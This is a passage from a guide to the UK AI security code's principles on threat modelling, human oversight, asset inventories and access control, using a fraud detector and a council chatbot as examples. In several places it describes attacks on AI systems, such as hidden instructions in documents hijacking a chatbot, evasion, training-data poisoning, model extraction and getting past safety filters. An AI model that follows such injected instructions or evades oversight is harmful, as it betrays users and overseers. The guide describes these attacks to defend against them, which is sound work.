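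ATT&CK remains the right catalogue for ordinary break-ins, such as someone using a stolen password to open the folder that holds the model's weights. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) dates version 20 to October 2026 and notes that it now also includes techniques focused on AI.

### Scoring the fraud detector

Sotiropoulos suggests rating risks by likelihood and impact, and his examples show that the same attack can get different ratings depending on how the AI system is used. He rates indirect prompt injection "High" for a chatbot used in recruitment but "Low" for one that summarises internal documents. For a fraud detector, he rates evasion and poisoning "High".

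Such labels are enough to rank threats, but the company needs estimates in money to judge whether a control is worth its price. The expected yearly loss is the chance of an incident in a year multiplied by the loss it would cause. All the figures below are illustrative, and the losses include those of the banks and their customers.

| Threat | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Control | Yearly cost | Expected loss with control |
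|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: thieves reshape payments to score low | 60% | £400,000 | £240,000 | Fixed rules on total transfers; training on crafted examples | £60,000 | £80,000 |
| Poisoning: fraudsters plant payments in the training data | 10% | £900,000 | £90,000 | Checks on new training data; a retest on known frauds | £25,000 | £27,000 |
| Supply chain: someone swaps the open model for an altered copy | 2% | £2,000,000 | £40,000 | Hash checks and file scans | £3,000 | £10,000 |
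| Extraction: a customer's login is used to copy the model | 15% | £200,000 | £30,000 | Query limits and alerts for each bank | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Outage: a flood of requests stops the scoring | 20% | £100,000 | £20,000 | Simple fallback rules at the banks | £5,000 | £6,000 |
| Membership inference: an outsider learns that an account holder was a fraud victim | 2% | £150,000 | £3,000 | Retraining with added noise that hides individual records | £45,000 | £300 |

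The first five controls each save more than they cost. Together they cost £101,000 a year and reduce the expected loss by £287,000. Unlike the others, the fallback rules cut the damage from an outage, from £100,000 to £30,000, but leave its probability at 20%.

The threats in different rows are partly connected. An extracted copy of the model helps attackers with evasion, so query limits reduce the risk of evasion as well as extraction. If the company judges each control only against the threat in its own row, it will undervalue controls like query limits.

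### Accepting a risk because the control costs too much

Provision 3.1.3 requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they identify. They can consider cost, among other factors, and match their choices to their "corporate risk tolerance". The provision applies to the company because it hosts the detector. Protection against membership inference would cost £45,000 a year and save £2,700, so the company can reasonably leave that control out, record why, and set a date to review the decision.

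The 2% is a guess, though, so the company should work out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. The control removes 90% of the expected loss, and it pays for itself when

chance × loss × 0.9 = £45,000.

With a loss of £150,000, the control breaks even only if the chance is about 33%, nearly 17 times the estimate. That margin is less safe than it looks, because the loss is also a guess, and one exposed fraud victim might lead a bank to cancel its contract. If the true chance is 10% and the true loss is £500,000, the control also breaks even. The estimates would then be too low by factors of about five and three, and both errors seem plausible.

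The decision to buy the poisoning checks depends more heavily on the guessed probability. The checks cost £25,000 and remove 70% of an expected loss of £90,000, which assumes a 10% chance of poisoning. If the chance is below about 4%, they are not worth the money. The company should probably buy them anyway, because it would waste only about £6,000 a year if the true chance were 3%, compared with the £38,000 a year it would lose by going without them if its estimate is right.

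Better data would help, but counts of past incidents can mislead. OWASP checked its 2026 ranking against what it describes as thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that organisations work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but low counts could also mean that victims don't notice injections or that most injections do little harm.

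A workshop that scores threats by show of hands could easily underrate elevation of privilege and denial of service. In the user study *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), most participants were least concerned about these two threats to machine-learning models. Participants saw information disclosure and data tampering as the most critical. However, elevation of privilege and denial of service are closely related to excessive agency and unbounded consumption, two of the risks that rose in OWASP's list for language models.

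Expected loss also does not account for whether an organisation could survive a bad year. The altered model has an expected loss of £40,000, but the loss would be £2 million if it happened. A company with £1 million in reserves should be willing to pay more than £40,000 to avoid that risk, and the reference to risk tolerance in 3.1.3 allows for this.

It is harder to decide whose losses to count. Suppose the banks refund the victims and the company bears only a tenth of the cost of evasion. The evasion controls then save the company £16,000 instead of £160,000 but still cost £60,000, so it has a financial reason to leave them out. Sotiropoulos says that a threat model should capture the effects on stakeholders, but 3.1.3 refers to "corporate" risk tolerance and doesn't rule out counting only the company's own losses. A bank would do well to ask which losses the company included. Data protection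 law may also require a safeguard that costs the company more than it saves.

### When to repeat the exercise

Under 3.1.1, the organisation shall address any security risks that arise when it introduces or updates a setting or configuration option, at any stage of the system's life. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a chatbot that starts to collect user feedback, which gives attackers a new input to exploit. His examples for the fraud detector are changes to the model's features, the detection threshold and the tables of risky locations.

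Even a small change to a threshold can make an attack easier. If a bank raises the score at which it holds payments from 0.90 to 0.95, a thief whose payment scores 0.93 no longer has to disguise it. A ten-minute review and a note on the ticket are enough for this change. A fuller review makes sense when a change adds a data source, a type of input, a tool or a new group of users, or when it weakens an existing control.

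Some important changes don't involve the organisation's settings, such as a supplier's new model version or an attack on a similar system elsewhere. *Threat modelling*, from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), covers some of these with a broader rule that requires the agency's teams to repeat threat modelling after any significant change or security incident, when they connect to a new partner or service, and at least once a year. An organisation that follows the code could adopt the same list to meet the recommendation on regular reviews.

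### Functions that nobody uses

Many language models accept images and sound as well as text. If a system uses only text, the other functions give an attacker extra ways in without benefiting the organisation. Provision 3.1.2 therefore requires Developers to manage the risks of "superfluous functionalities".

The council can't remove image input from a model that it reaches through a supplier's API. It can leave the upload button off its web page, but an attacker can skip the page and send an image straight to the council's server. The server should therefore reject anything except text, which is the kind of API blocking Sotiropoulos recommends. The council should also check what its own software sends to the model. If the software sends scanned pages from planning documents as images, the threat model has to include instructions hidden in those scans.

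A language model's general abilities are harder to switch off. A planning chatbot can probably also write essays and computer code, and some people will use it for that at the council's expense. Filters will stop some of these requests, and a cap on the number and length of messages limits the bill for the rest.

### Passing on what the Developer can't fix

When Developers can't resolve a threat, provision 3.2 requires them to tell System Operators, who need the information for their own threat models. System Operators must then tell End-users. The communication should describe the risks in detail, their possible effects, and what to do about them.

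In the running examples, the model supplier tells the council that documents can contain hidden instructions, and the council warns residents to check an application's status on the planning register. The fraud company tells the banks that some evasion will succeed. Sotiropoulos suggests that the banks monitor incoming payments for suspicious patterns in real time. The banks' fraud analysts also need to know that some evasion will succeed, because a low score doesn't prove that a payment is legitimate.

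Provision 3.2 has two gaps. It requires threats to be communicated only as far as End-users, so the banks have no duty under it to tell account holders, who are Affected Entities. It also covers only threats that Developers "cannot" resolve, which leaves out those they could resolve but consider too expensive to fix. The company's decision on membership inference falls into this second gap. The company should tell the banks anyway, since the exposed records would belong to their customers.

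Telling people about an unfixed weakness could also help attackers. MITRE ATLAS lists searching for published analyses of AI vulnerabilities as an attack technique and rates it "Demonstrated". Another entry describes how an attacker who learns which open model an organisation started from can build a more realistic copy to practise attacks on.

But secrecy gives limited protection. Carminati, Santini and colleagues point out in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* that an attacker can train a substitute model and use it to craft evasive inputs without full knowledge of the target. A company can keep the details of an ordinary software flaw quiet until a patch is ready, but no complete patch for prompt injection is in sight, so waiting would only leave users uninformed.

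Whether a disclosure helps attackers depends on how detailed it is. Attackers already know that language models can follow hidden instructions, so they learn nothing new from the council's warning, while residents gain a reason to check the register. Attackers would learn something useful if the fraud company published which amounts and intervals tend to score low. The banks need that information to write their own rules, but the company can share it with them in confidence. Provision 3.2 allows this because it requires telling End-users about the threat but only recommends the detailed description.

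### The risk that remains

Provision 3.4 recommends that Developers and System Operators continuously monitor and review their infrastructure according to their risk appetite. It also warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. DSIT doesn't specify the comparison, but it is presumably with conventional software.

The fraud detector fits that description because, with five controls in place and one risk accepted, the expected loss is still £136,000 a year, including £80,000 from evasion. More spending would reduce this loss but not eliminate it, because thieves can keep adapting their payments to what the model has learned. If a supplier's threat model shows no remaining risk for an AI system, the supplier has probably left something out.

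These estimates also go out of date as attacks and defences change. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, the company learns that a new version of its base model resists evasion better, so it adopts and retrains that version. In another, a chatbot's operator hears that attackers have started using emoticons to get past safety measures, so it builds a filter. The fraud company could review its estimates routinely by having someone read each monthly ATLAS release and note whether any technique tagged for predictive AI changes a row in the table.

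### How threat models fail

Many teams write an accurate threat model and never open it again. An assessor can check for this by comparing the document's date with the system's change log. If the company wrote its threat model in March, moved the threshold in May and added location data in July, the threat model should have entries for May and July. Sotiropoulos suggests requiring a threat model before approving deployment, which ensures that one exists at launch but not that the team updates it after later changes.

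Another common fault is copying a threat model from a different system. A fraud detector's threat model that discusses prompt injection at length but never mentions the banks' labels almost certainly began as someone else's document about a chatbot. Templates can still help. In the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, seven members of the development team reviewed the three methods and asked for templates and short training sessions to make the work practical. A good template supplies the headings and leaves the team to name its own data stores, boundaries and attackers.

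A team may also treat the supplier's model as a closed box. The diagram then ends at an arrow marked "AI service" and doesn't show who can change the model, which version is running, what data the supplier keeps or what kinds of input it accepts. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that none of the three published methods could represent third-party AI components and their supply-chain risks. The council has to add these by hand and get the missing details from its supplier, which Principle 7 covers.

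Even a thorough threat model may not lead to any changes. DfE's *Threat modelling policy* requires teams to document the results and use them in their risk treatment plans, and the developers in the study wanted the findings linked to their ticketing system. To test for this, an assessor can pick the three highest-scoring threats and ask to see the code, setting or contract clause that the organisation changed because of each one.

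## Human oversight (Principle 4)

Some risks in a threat model get a low rating because a person will check the system's output before it does harm. Principle 4 mainly aims to make such checks work. Four of its five provisions are recommendations. Developers and System Operators should build in and maintain ways for people to oversee the system (4.1), and should tell End-users which uses they prohibit (4.5). Developers should also make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for (4.2), and verify that the system contains the security controls the Data Custodian specified (4.4).

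The only requirement, 4.3, applies where "human oversight is a risk control". In that case, Developers, System Operators or both shall design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight. An organisation can avoid this duty if it does not count human oversight as a risk control, but it then has to rate its risks as if there were no oversight.

The council's confirmation page falls under 4.3 because the council is relying on residents to reject bookings they didn't ask for. A bank's review of suspicious payments does too, if the bank relies on it in its risk register. DSIT doesn't define "technical measures", but a memo telling analysts to be careful surely isn't one. A review screen that blocks a payment until an analyst has opened its history would qualify. The fraud company can build that screen, but only the bank can test how its analysts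 use it, so their contract should set out who does what.

### Approving an action or reversing it

Sotiropoulos matches the type of oversight to the impact of the action. If a chatbot schedules appointments or orders office supplies, he considers it enough that someone can override the action by cancelling it afterwards. If it puts together personalised packages for customers, the legal and reputational risks are high, so an operator has to review and approve each package before release.

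By this standard the council could let its chatbot book appointments without prior approval, because a wrong booking wastes a slot and anyone can cancel it. With the confirmation page, the resident also has to approve each booking first. That helps against a hidden instruction in a planning document, but not against someone who wants to fill the calendar and will confirm every booking. The council therefore also needs an override that works in bulk. If a script books, say, 300 slots overnight, officers shouldn't have to cancel them one at a time.

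The choice depends on more than impact, because an override only works if somebody notices the mistake while they can still undo it. A bank can end an unnecessary hold on a payment within minutes, but may never recover money released to a thief. It therefore makes sense to hold high-scoring payments automatically and have an analyst approve their release. Low-scoring payments go through without review, so the analyst won't catch a thief who has evaded the detector.

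One of Sotiropoulos's variants is a council chatbot that also handles planning applications. An officer should approve any refusal before the council sends it, and data protection law is also relevant.

### The new rules on automated decisions

The implementation guide tells organisations to design oversight to meet Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main UK data protection law. It describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. That was correct in January 2025, but Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive.

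The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). An organisation may now generally make significant decisions automatically if it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

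Two restrictions remain. The first covers decisions based even partly on special category data, such as data on health or religion. These decisions need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and the latter also requires a legal basis for the decision or a contract that makes it necessary. The fraud detector uses only transaction data, but payments to a clinic or a church can reveal this kind of information, so the banks should get advice on whether the restriction applies. The second restriction prohibits solely automated significant decisions where the organisation's legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of pre-approved public-interest purposes.

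A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects the person involved to consider the relevant data and to have both the training to understand the system and the authority to change the outcome. Every decision needs this involvement before the organisation applies it, so designing the system or doing spot checks doesn't count. The table applies these tests to four ways a bank might freeze accounts, a decision the ICO lists as potentially significant.

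| How the bank freezes an account | Meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|
| The detector's score triggers the freeze, and an analyst reviews it the next day | No, because the review comes too late |
| The score triggers the freeze, and a supervisor checks one case in twenty | No, because most cases get no check |
| The detector proposes a freeze, and an analyst approves every proposal within seconds | Probably not, because the approval looks like a token gesture |
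| The detector proposes a freeze, and a trained analyst studies the account and decides | Yes |

In the first three cases, the bank needs the safeguards whenever the freeze is a significant decision. Sotiropoulos accepts a later override for low-impact actions. Such an override can provide the "human intervention" safeguard, but it doesn't make the original decision any less automated. The ICO draws this distinction in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), which also gives organisations up to one month to act on a person's request, or up to three months if the case is complex. A customer who can't pay the rent needs an answer much sooner, so the bank should set a shorter deadline.

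The council's appointments are unlikely to count as significant decisions. But refusing a planning application has a legal effect, so a chatbot that did this by itself would need all four safeguards.

The ICO's interpretation could still change. Its consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and *Technology*, its list of guidance in development, scheduled the final version for "Winter 2026". The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026 and has the same powers. On 13 November, its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow, and the regulator has been collecting evidence on AI agents for it, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the bank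 should record which version of the rules it used.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

An organisation can believe that people are in charge of a decision when they aren't. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO concluded that many employers using such tools were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. This finding is a good reason to take the word "verify" in 4.3 seriously, although the sample was small and from one field, and the ICO examined whether people had real influence, not how many errors they caught. The danger is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it.

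Sotiropoulos recommends regularly testing how accurate the reviewers are, for instance whether fraud analysts can tell real fraud from false alarms. One way to do this is to plant cases with known errors among the ordinary ones. Suppose a bank's analysts review 1,000 of the detector's decisions, some to hold a payment and some to release it. All the figures that follow are illustrative. The model is wrong in 50 cases, and the analysts catch 60% of the errors:

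errors that get through = 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 20.

In practice, the bank knows about only the 30 errors its analysts corrected, not all 50. If the analysts also caught 60% of the planted errors, the bank can estimate the total as 30 / 0.60 = 50 and conclude that about 20 got through.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the bank plants crude errors and the analysts catch 90% of them, the same calculation gives 33 errors in total and only about 3 missed, when the analysts actually missed 20. Thieves disguise their payments, so the test should include disguised ones. Earlier frauds that both the detector and the analysts missed would work well, with the account details changed.

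A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If analysts catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%, and between 13 and 27 real errors would get through. Planting more errors narrows the range, but planting 50 in a single batch of 1,000 would double the number of errors the analysts see and might make them unusually alert. The bank could instead plant ten in each of five batches. It must also make sure that no decision on a planted case reaches the live payment system.

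An average of 60% can hide a steep decline over the day. The table shows what happens if the analysts are fresh for the first 500 decisions and tired for the rest.

| Decisions | Model errors | Catch rate | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| Last 500 | 25 | 40% | 10 | 15 |
| Whole day | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Whole day, if analysts are tired from the start | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |

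Three quarters of the missed errors come from the second half of the day. If the bank cuts staff and everyone starts the morning tired, 30 errors get through instead of 20, even though the model hasn't changed.

Reviewers also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 2% of the model's 950 correct decisions, they add 19 errors. On an ordinary day, 39 decisions end up wrong, compared with 50 without review. When the analysts are tired, the total is 49, so the bank is paying for a review that removes one error in a thousand decisions. A bank that measures only the catch rate will therefore overrate its analysts, though counting errors isn't quite enough either, since a missed fraud usually costs more than a needless hold.

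Approval rates can't replace this kind of test. If residents confirm 99% of the bookings the chatbot proposes, either the proposals are nearly always right or the residents aren't reading them. The same ambiguity arises with any AI agent that asks permission before it acts. The council could give volunteers a test version that sometimes proposes the wrong day, then count how many confirm it anyway.

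If the results are poor, the bank can shorten review sessions or limit the number of cases per analyst. It could also have analysts record their own judgement before they see the model's score, which makes it harder to simply agree with the model. Raising the threshold for review shortens the queue, but more payments go through without an analyst seeing them.

### Explanations as an aid to reviewers

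For the fraud detector, Sotiropoulos suggests a dashboard that explains each flagged payment using SHAP or LIME, two methods for estimating which features of an input drove a model's output. SHAP credits each feature with the average amount it adds to the score, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a typical payment scores 0.10. Knowing only the amount raises the score to 0.40, knowing only the hour raises it to 0.20, and knowing both raises it to 0.90. The amount adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with 0.50. The hour adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so it gets 0.30, and the two credits sum to the full rise of 0.80.

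LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the payment, scores them with the detector, and fits a simple model to the scores. This model approximates the detector near that payment. Because LIME picks the copies at random, running it twice can give somewhat different explanations.

Both methods can help an analyst notice that a score rests on something irrelevant. But they only explain how the model reached the score, which could still be wrong. For the detector that fraudsters poisoned with harmless £19.99 payments at three in the morning, SHAP would correctly show that the amount and the hour lowered the score, and an analyst might find that reassuring. To catch the fraud, the analyst needs information from outside the model, such as a call to the customer or the history of the receiving account.

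Sotiropoulos also presents these explanations as a way to comply with Article 22. Under the new rules, they can contribute to the information a bank must give a customer about an automated decision. But they don't amount to meaningful human involvement, because an analyst can have a perfect explanation and still approve everything.

One suggestion for a chatbot that sorts requests by urgency is to show reviewers a summary of its reasoning. But if the language model writes that summary, an attacker who has hijacked the model can influence the summary too. A planning officer checking a council's chatbot is better off seeing the passages it retrieved next to the official status from the register.

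### The Data Custodian's controls

Provision 4.4 addresses a different failure, where the Data Custodian sets a rule and the software doesn't follow it. Sotiropoulos's examples of such rules are that chat records are automatically deleted when the custodian's retention period ends, and that anonymisation actually protects customers' privacy. Reading the settings isn't enough to verify either one.

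The council's records team allows the chatbot to search only published documents. A developer can test this by putting a unique phrase in an unpublished draft and asking the chatbot about it. To test deletion, the developer can create a dummy conversation, wait for the retention period to end, and check whether the conversation is still in the database or the logs. At the fraud company, someone outside the data team could try to match supposedly anonymous payments to known customers. Removing names may not make the payments anonymous, since a few exact amounts and times can identify a person.

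Provision 4.4 covers only the controls that the custodian specified. If the records team never set a retention period, the developers have nothing to verify and can comply while keeping every conversation indefinitely. The written approval that the council collects under 2.5 should therefore list the controls along with the permitted documents and uses.

### Prohibited uses

Sotiropoulos imagines a company learning through threat modelling that someone could use its fraud detector to monitor a person's spending habits without consent. The company would prohibit this in its documentation, train users on the limits and audit how they use the system. Access controls alone won't stop a bank analyst from looking up a former partner's payments, because the analyst has a valid login and may need no technical skill.

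Provision 4.5 only recommends making End-users aware of prohibited uses. Where the warning appears matters, because few people will read a rule deep in the terms of use. Sotiropoulos suggests that a chatbot that summarises documents should tell users at the start of each conversation not to upload classified material. The council could similarly ask residents not to enter a neighbour's personal details, and tell its officers never to treat the chatbot's answer as a decision on an application.

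Besides awareness, Sotiropoulos recommends automated monitoring for prohibited uses, which belongs with Principle 12. The bank could start simply by requiring analysts to enter a case number before they open an account's history. This takes a few seconds, and an auditor can check whether the case is real or was invented by an analyst to spy on, say, a former partner.

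## Asset inventories, access control and protected environments (Principles 5 and 6)

Requiring a case number protects payment data when analysts open it through the bank's own screen, but the fraud company also has copies in its training set, test files and backups that can be opened without one. The company can only protect these copies if it knows they exist, so Principle 5 begins with an inventory.

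Provision 5.1 requires Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how those assets depend on each other. Provision 5.2 also requires them to have processes and tools to track, authenticate, version and secure those assets. DSIT doesn't define "asset". A workable test is to count an item as an asset if changing it would change what the system does or leaking it would hurt someone.

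That test covers much more than programs and servers. The fraud company has to list its training sets, the banks' labels, the weights and each bank's threshold for holding payments. If it modifies the open model with an adapter (a small file of extra weights), it needs separate entries for the adapter and the base model. It also has to list the evaluation set, because if those test cases end up in the training data, the detector will score well on them without being any better at catching fraud.

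### An inventory for the council's chatbot

The versions and dates in this sample are illustrative. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, and the search compares these lists to find relevant text.

| Asset | Version | Depends on | Owner | In an ordinary software inventory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server and code libraries | Release 3.2 | Cloud host | Digital team | Yes |
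| Supplier's language model | September release | Supplier's API | Digital team | Only as "external service" |
| System prompt | 14 | Language model release | Digital team | No |
| Published planning documents | Copy of 2 December | Planning records system | Records team | Perhaps, as a database |
| Embedding model | 2 | Supplier's API | Digital team | Only as "external service" |
| Embeddings of the documents | Built 2 December | Documents; embedding model 2 | Digital team | No |
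| Booking tool, with the description the model reads | 3 | Booking system | Digital team | The code, but not the description |
| Evaluation set of 240 questions | 6 | Planning rules in force | Planning officers | No |
| Conversation logs | Last 90 days | Web server | Records team | As storage, but not as personal data |
| API key for the model | Issued 1 October | Supplier account | Digital team | Often not |

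The "depends on" column is the most useful part when something changes. Suppose the council discovers that a published document contains an objector's phone number. Deleting the document isn't enough, because the search may keep a copy of the passage alongside its embedding, and the logs may hold answers that quoted it. If the digital team upgrades the embedding model, it has to rebuild every embedding, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable and mixing them would make the search return the wrong passages.

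For 5.2, Sotiropoulos recommends keeping text and code in ordinary version control and trained models in a model registry, a store that records each version. Only an approved automated process should be able to change the live versions, and a change made any other way should trigger an alert. An assessor can test this by comparing the system prompt in the live chatbot's settings with version 14. If they differ, the inventory is out of date or somebody has bypassed the process.

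### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. Sotiropoulos's guide described SBOMs for AI systems as an emerging field and suggested that the fraud company build its own, but there is now much more existing work to draw on.

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), identifies two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. Both can describe AI, and CycloneDX has supported machine-learning models since version 1.5. CycloneDX version 1.7 became a formal standard in December 2025 with Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025).

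The March 2026 edition of OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains how to record a model's datasets, training environment, prompt templates and limitations. Many models have no version numbers of the usual kind, so the guide identifies a model by the code that its hosting site assigns to each change. It recommends separate entries for compressed copies of a model, which are often stored in the same download folder. If an entry had only the model's name, the fraud company couldn't tell which file it had started from.

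SPDX added AI models and datasets in version 3.0. ISO's draft, *SPDX® Specification V3.0*, will replace the 2021 international standard. A release candidate for version 3.1 updates the AI and dataset parts and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*). These relationships are the interdependencies that provision 5.1 refers to, such as one model deriving from another. For the fraud company, the choice of format matters less than whether the banks' tools can read it.

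On minimum contents, the main government guidance comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), whose May 2026 list the NCSC published jointly with its counterparts abroad. It is voluntary and contains 50 elements in seven groups:

- the bill of materials itself, such as its author, version and signature;
- the system as a whole, including its components and how data flows between them;
- each model, including its producer, its hash and the models it derives from;
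- each dataset, including its origin, licence and sensitivity;
- the supporting hardware and software;
- security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities;
- security and performance measurements.

The list has no separate element for system prompts, although the council could enter its prompt as a system component. The working group considered but left out an element for how much a system can decide or do by itself, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways. These omissions are serious for the chatbot, because the prompt shapes every answer and the booking permissions determine how much harm a hijacked model can do. The API key, however, should never appear in a document meant for outsiders. The council therefore needs a fuller internal inventory, from which it can produce a bill of materials to share.

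CISA's July 2026 document applies to all software and adds no AI elements, referring readers to the G7 list instead. It lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code, so an SBOM can meet CISA's minimum without mentioning any datasets. This is a step back from 2023, when CISA's position was that SBOMs should capture AI models and their data, as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). But CISA's rule that authors should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld is very useful for AI. If the council's supplier refuses to describe its training data, an entry of "withheld by supplier" gives the council something to raise at the next contract renewal, whereas a blank could be mistaken for an oversight.

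### AI tools that nobody recorded

An inventory can be accurate about every asset it lists and still omit one that puts data at risk. Suppose a council planning officer pastes 180 objection letters into a free AI website to summarise them. The letters contain names, addresses and a few medical details. Since the website isn't in the inventory, nobody has checked how long it keeps text or whether it trains models on the text. If the website later announces a data breach, the council won't know that it needs to warn residents.

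The code fits this case awkwardly. The letters are among the council's assets under provision 5.1, but the website hardly is. Provision 5.4 fits better because it requires End-users, as well as the other three groups, to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. This is surprising because DSIT says it created the End-user group to cover people whom the code expects others to inform and protect. Provision 5.4 puts the officer in breach, but it's unlikely to change what a busy officer does.

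The council can look for such tools in network logs, expense claims and accounts that staff opened with a council email address. It should also ask staff directly and promise not to punish honest answers. Blocking the websites may only move the work to personal phones, where the council can't see it. Providing an approved summariser would probably do more good, and the council can then list it in the inventory along with the kinds of document staff may give it.

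### Protecting confidential data and weights

For 5.4, Sotiropoulos recommends encrypting stored and transmitted data, requiring a second login factor, limiting access by role and raising an alert when someone reads sensitive files in an unusual way. Encrypting stored data helps if a thief takes the disk or a backup. But the system decrypts the files for anyone with a valid login, so dealing with an intruder who has one depends on access limits and alerts.

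Provision 5.4.2 requires Developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or model weights could be confidential. It applies only to Developers. If a bank ran the fraud detector in its own data centre, it would hold the weights as a System Operator, and the company would have to rely on 5.2 and a contract clause. The guide gives no separate examples for 5.4.2 and refers back to 5.4, so organisations must work out for themselves what "proportionate" means.

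The theft of the fraud company's model could do much more harm than the cost of making it suggests, because a private copy makes the model easier to evade. The company started from a public model, so a thief who steals the finished weights saves perhaps £80,000 of further training (an illustrative figure). The company can replace a stolen password in a minute, but it can't reverse the theft of a model, because the thief keeps the copy even after the company trains a new one.

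A proportionate approach for a small firm might be to keep the weights and training data in storage that only the training process and two named engineers can read. The firm would also require a second login factor, set an alert on every download, and remove people's access on the day they leave. Common cloud services offer most of these controls, so the firm would mainly need staff time and wouldn't need its own data centre or guards.

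A frontier laboratory, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, has to expect much stronger attackers, possibly including foreign governments and its own employees. Sotiropoulos's guide gives the example of a company that builds a large language model and keeps the weights in isolated storage with a dedicated enclave, a closed-off part of the infrastructure, as CISA's joint guidance on deploying AI recommends. The large size of the laboratory's files also makes them slower to steal. If, for illustration, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and at most 10 gigabytes can leave the enclave each day, copying them takes 100 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A 400-megabyte fraud detector could be copied within the first hour under the same cap, so a small firm has to rely more on controlling who can open the file.

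A firm may wrongly judge what is "proportionate" by its own budget. A five-person company that loses payment records for two million people can do as much damage as a bank that loses them. An assessor should therefore ask for the threat model and check that the protections are based on the possible harm. A company that can't afford those protections could hold fewer records.

### Access control and separate environments

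Provision 6.1 requires Developers and System Operators to evaluate their access control frameworks and identify appropriate measures for APIs, models, data and pipelines (the automated steps that process data and train models). It does not require them to put the measures in place, though provisions 5.2 and 5.4 largely do.

At the fraud company, Sotiropoulos would let data scientists read the training data and machine-learning engineers tune the model, but neither group would get the other's permissions by default. The weak point is often the pipeline, which needs permission to read the data, write the weights and release the model. An engineer who can edit the pipeline's script can use all of the pipeline's permissions, whatever their own role allows. A second person should therefore approve every change to the script, as Sotiropoulos recommends for changes to critical models and data.

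Provision 6.3 requires Developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate. Training data that isn't based on public data shall be present only in the training and development environments, so that a break-in at the public-facing scoring service doesn't expose years of labelled payments. An assessor can check the separation by logging in to the scoring server and trying to open the training store, since a diagram showing the two as separate proves little.

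The rule is hard to apply because every payment in the training set first passed through the live service, so the same record may well exist in both places for a while. A sensible reading is that the assembled and labelled dataset must stay out of the live environment. The company can copy new payments into the training environment each night and block traffic in the other direction. It would struggle to comply if its model learned continuously from live payments, because the training data would arrive in the live environment. Yet provision 5.4.1, on checking and cleaning data, expressly allows for continuous learning. DSIT doesn't explain how to reconcile the two provisions.

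Sotiropoulos suggests using anonymised or invented transactions for development. These work for testing whether the software runs, but invented payments contain only the fraud patterns their author thought of. The company still needs real payments for training, which it can confine to the smaller, more closely guarded training environment.

### Cloud contracts

Much of this infrastructure will belong to a cloud provider. Provision 6.6 recommends that contracts with such providers support compliance with "the above requirements", presumably the rest of Principle 6. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a chatbot's developers leave a model provider that refuses to include certain terms in the contract. Their new provider's terms cover encryption, separation and retention of data, limited logging of customer data, and a ban on retraining models with it.

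Most councils have too little bargaining power to rewrite a large provider's standard terms, so their best chance of getting suitable terms is before they sign, when they can still choose another provider. Even a good contract covers only the provider's side. A provider can promise strong encryption and access controls while the council leaves its conversation logs in a folder that anyone on the internet can read. An assessor therefore needs to check the council's own settings as well as the contract.

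### Limits on API use

Under 6.2, a Developer that offers an API to external customers or collaborators shall apply controls that mitigate attacks through it. DSIT's example is a limit on how fast customers can query the model, which slows down model extraction. The time an attacker needs is

days = queries needed / (daily limit per account × number of accounts).

Suppose copying a model takes 100,000 queries and each account is limited to 1,000 a day. An attacker would need 100 days with one account, but only one day with 100 accounts. To make copying take 100 days even with 100 accounts, the Developer would have to cut the limit to 10 queries a day, which would make the service useless to most paying customers. How well a per-account limit protects the model therefore depends on the checks on who can open an account.

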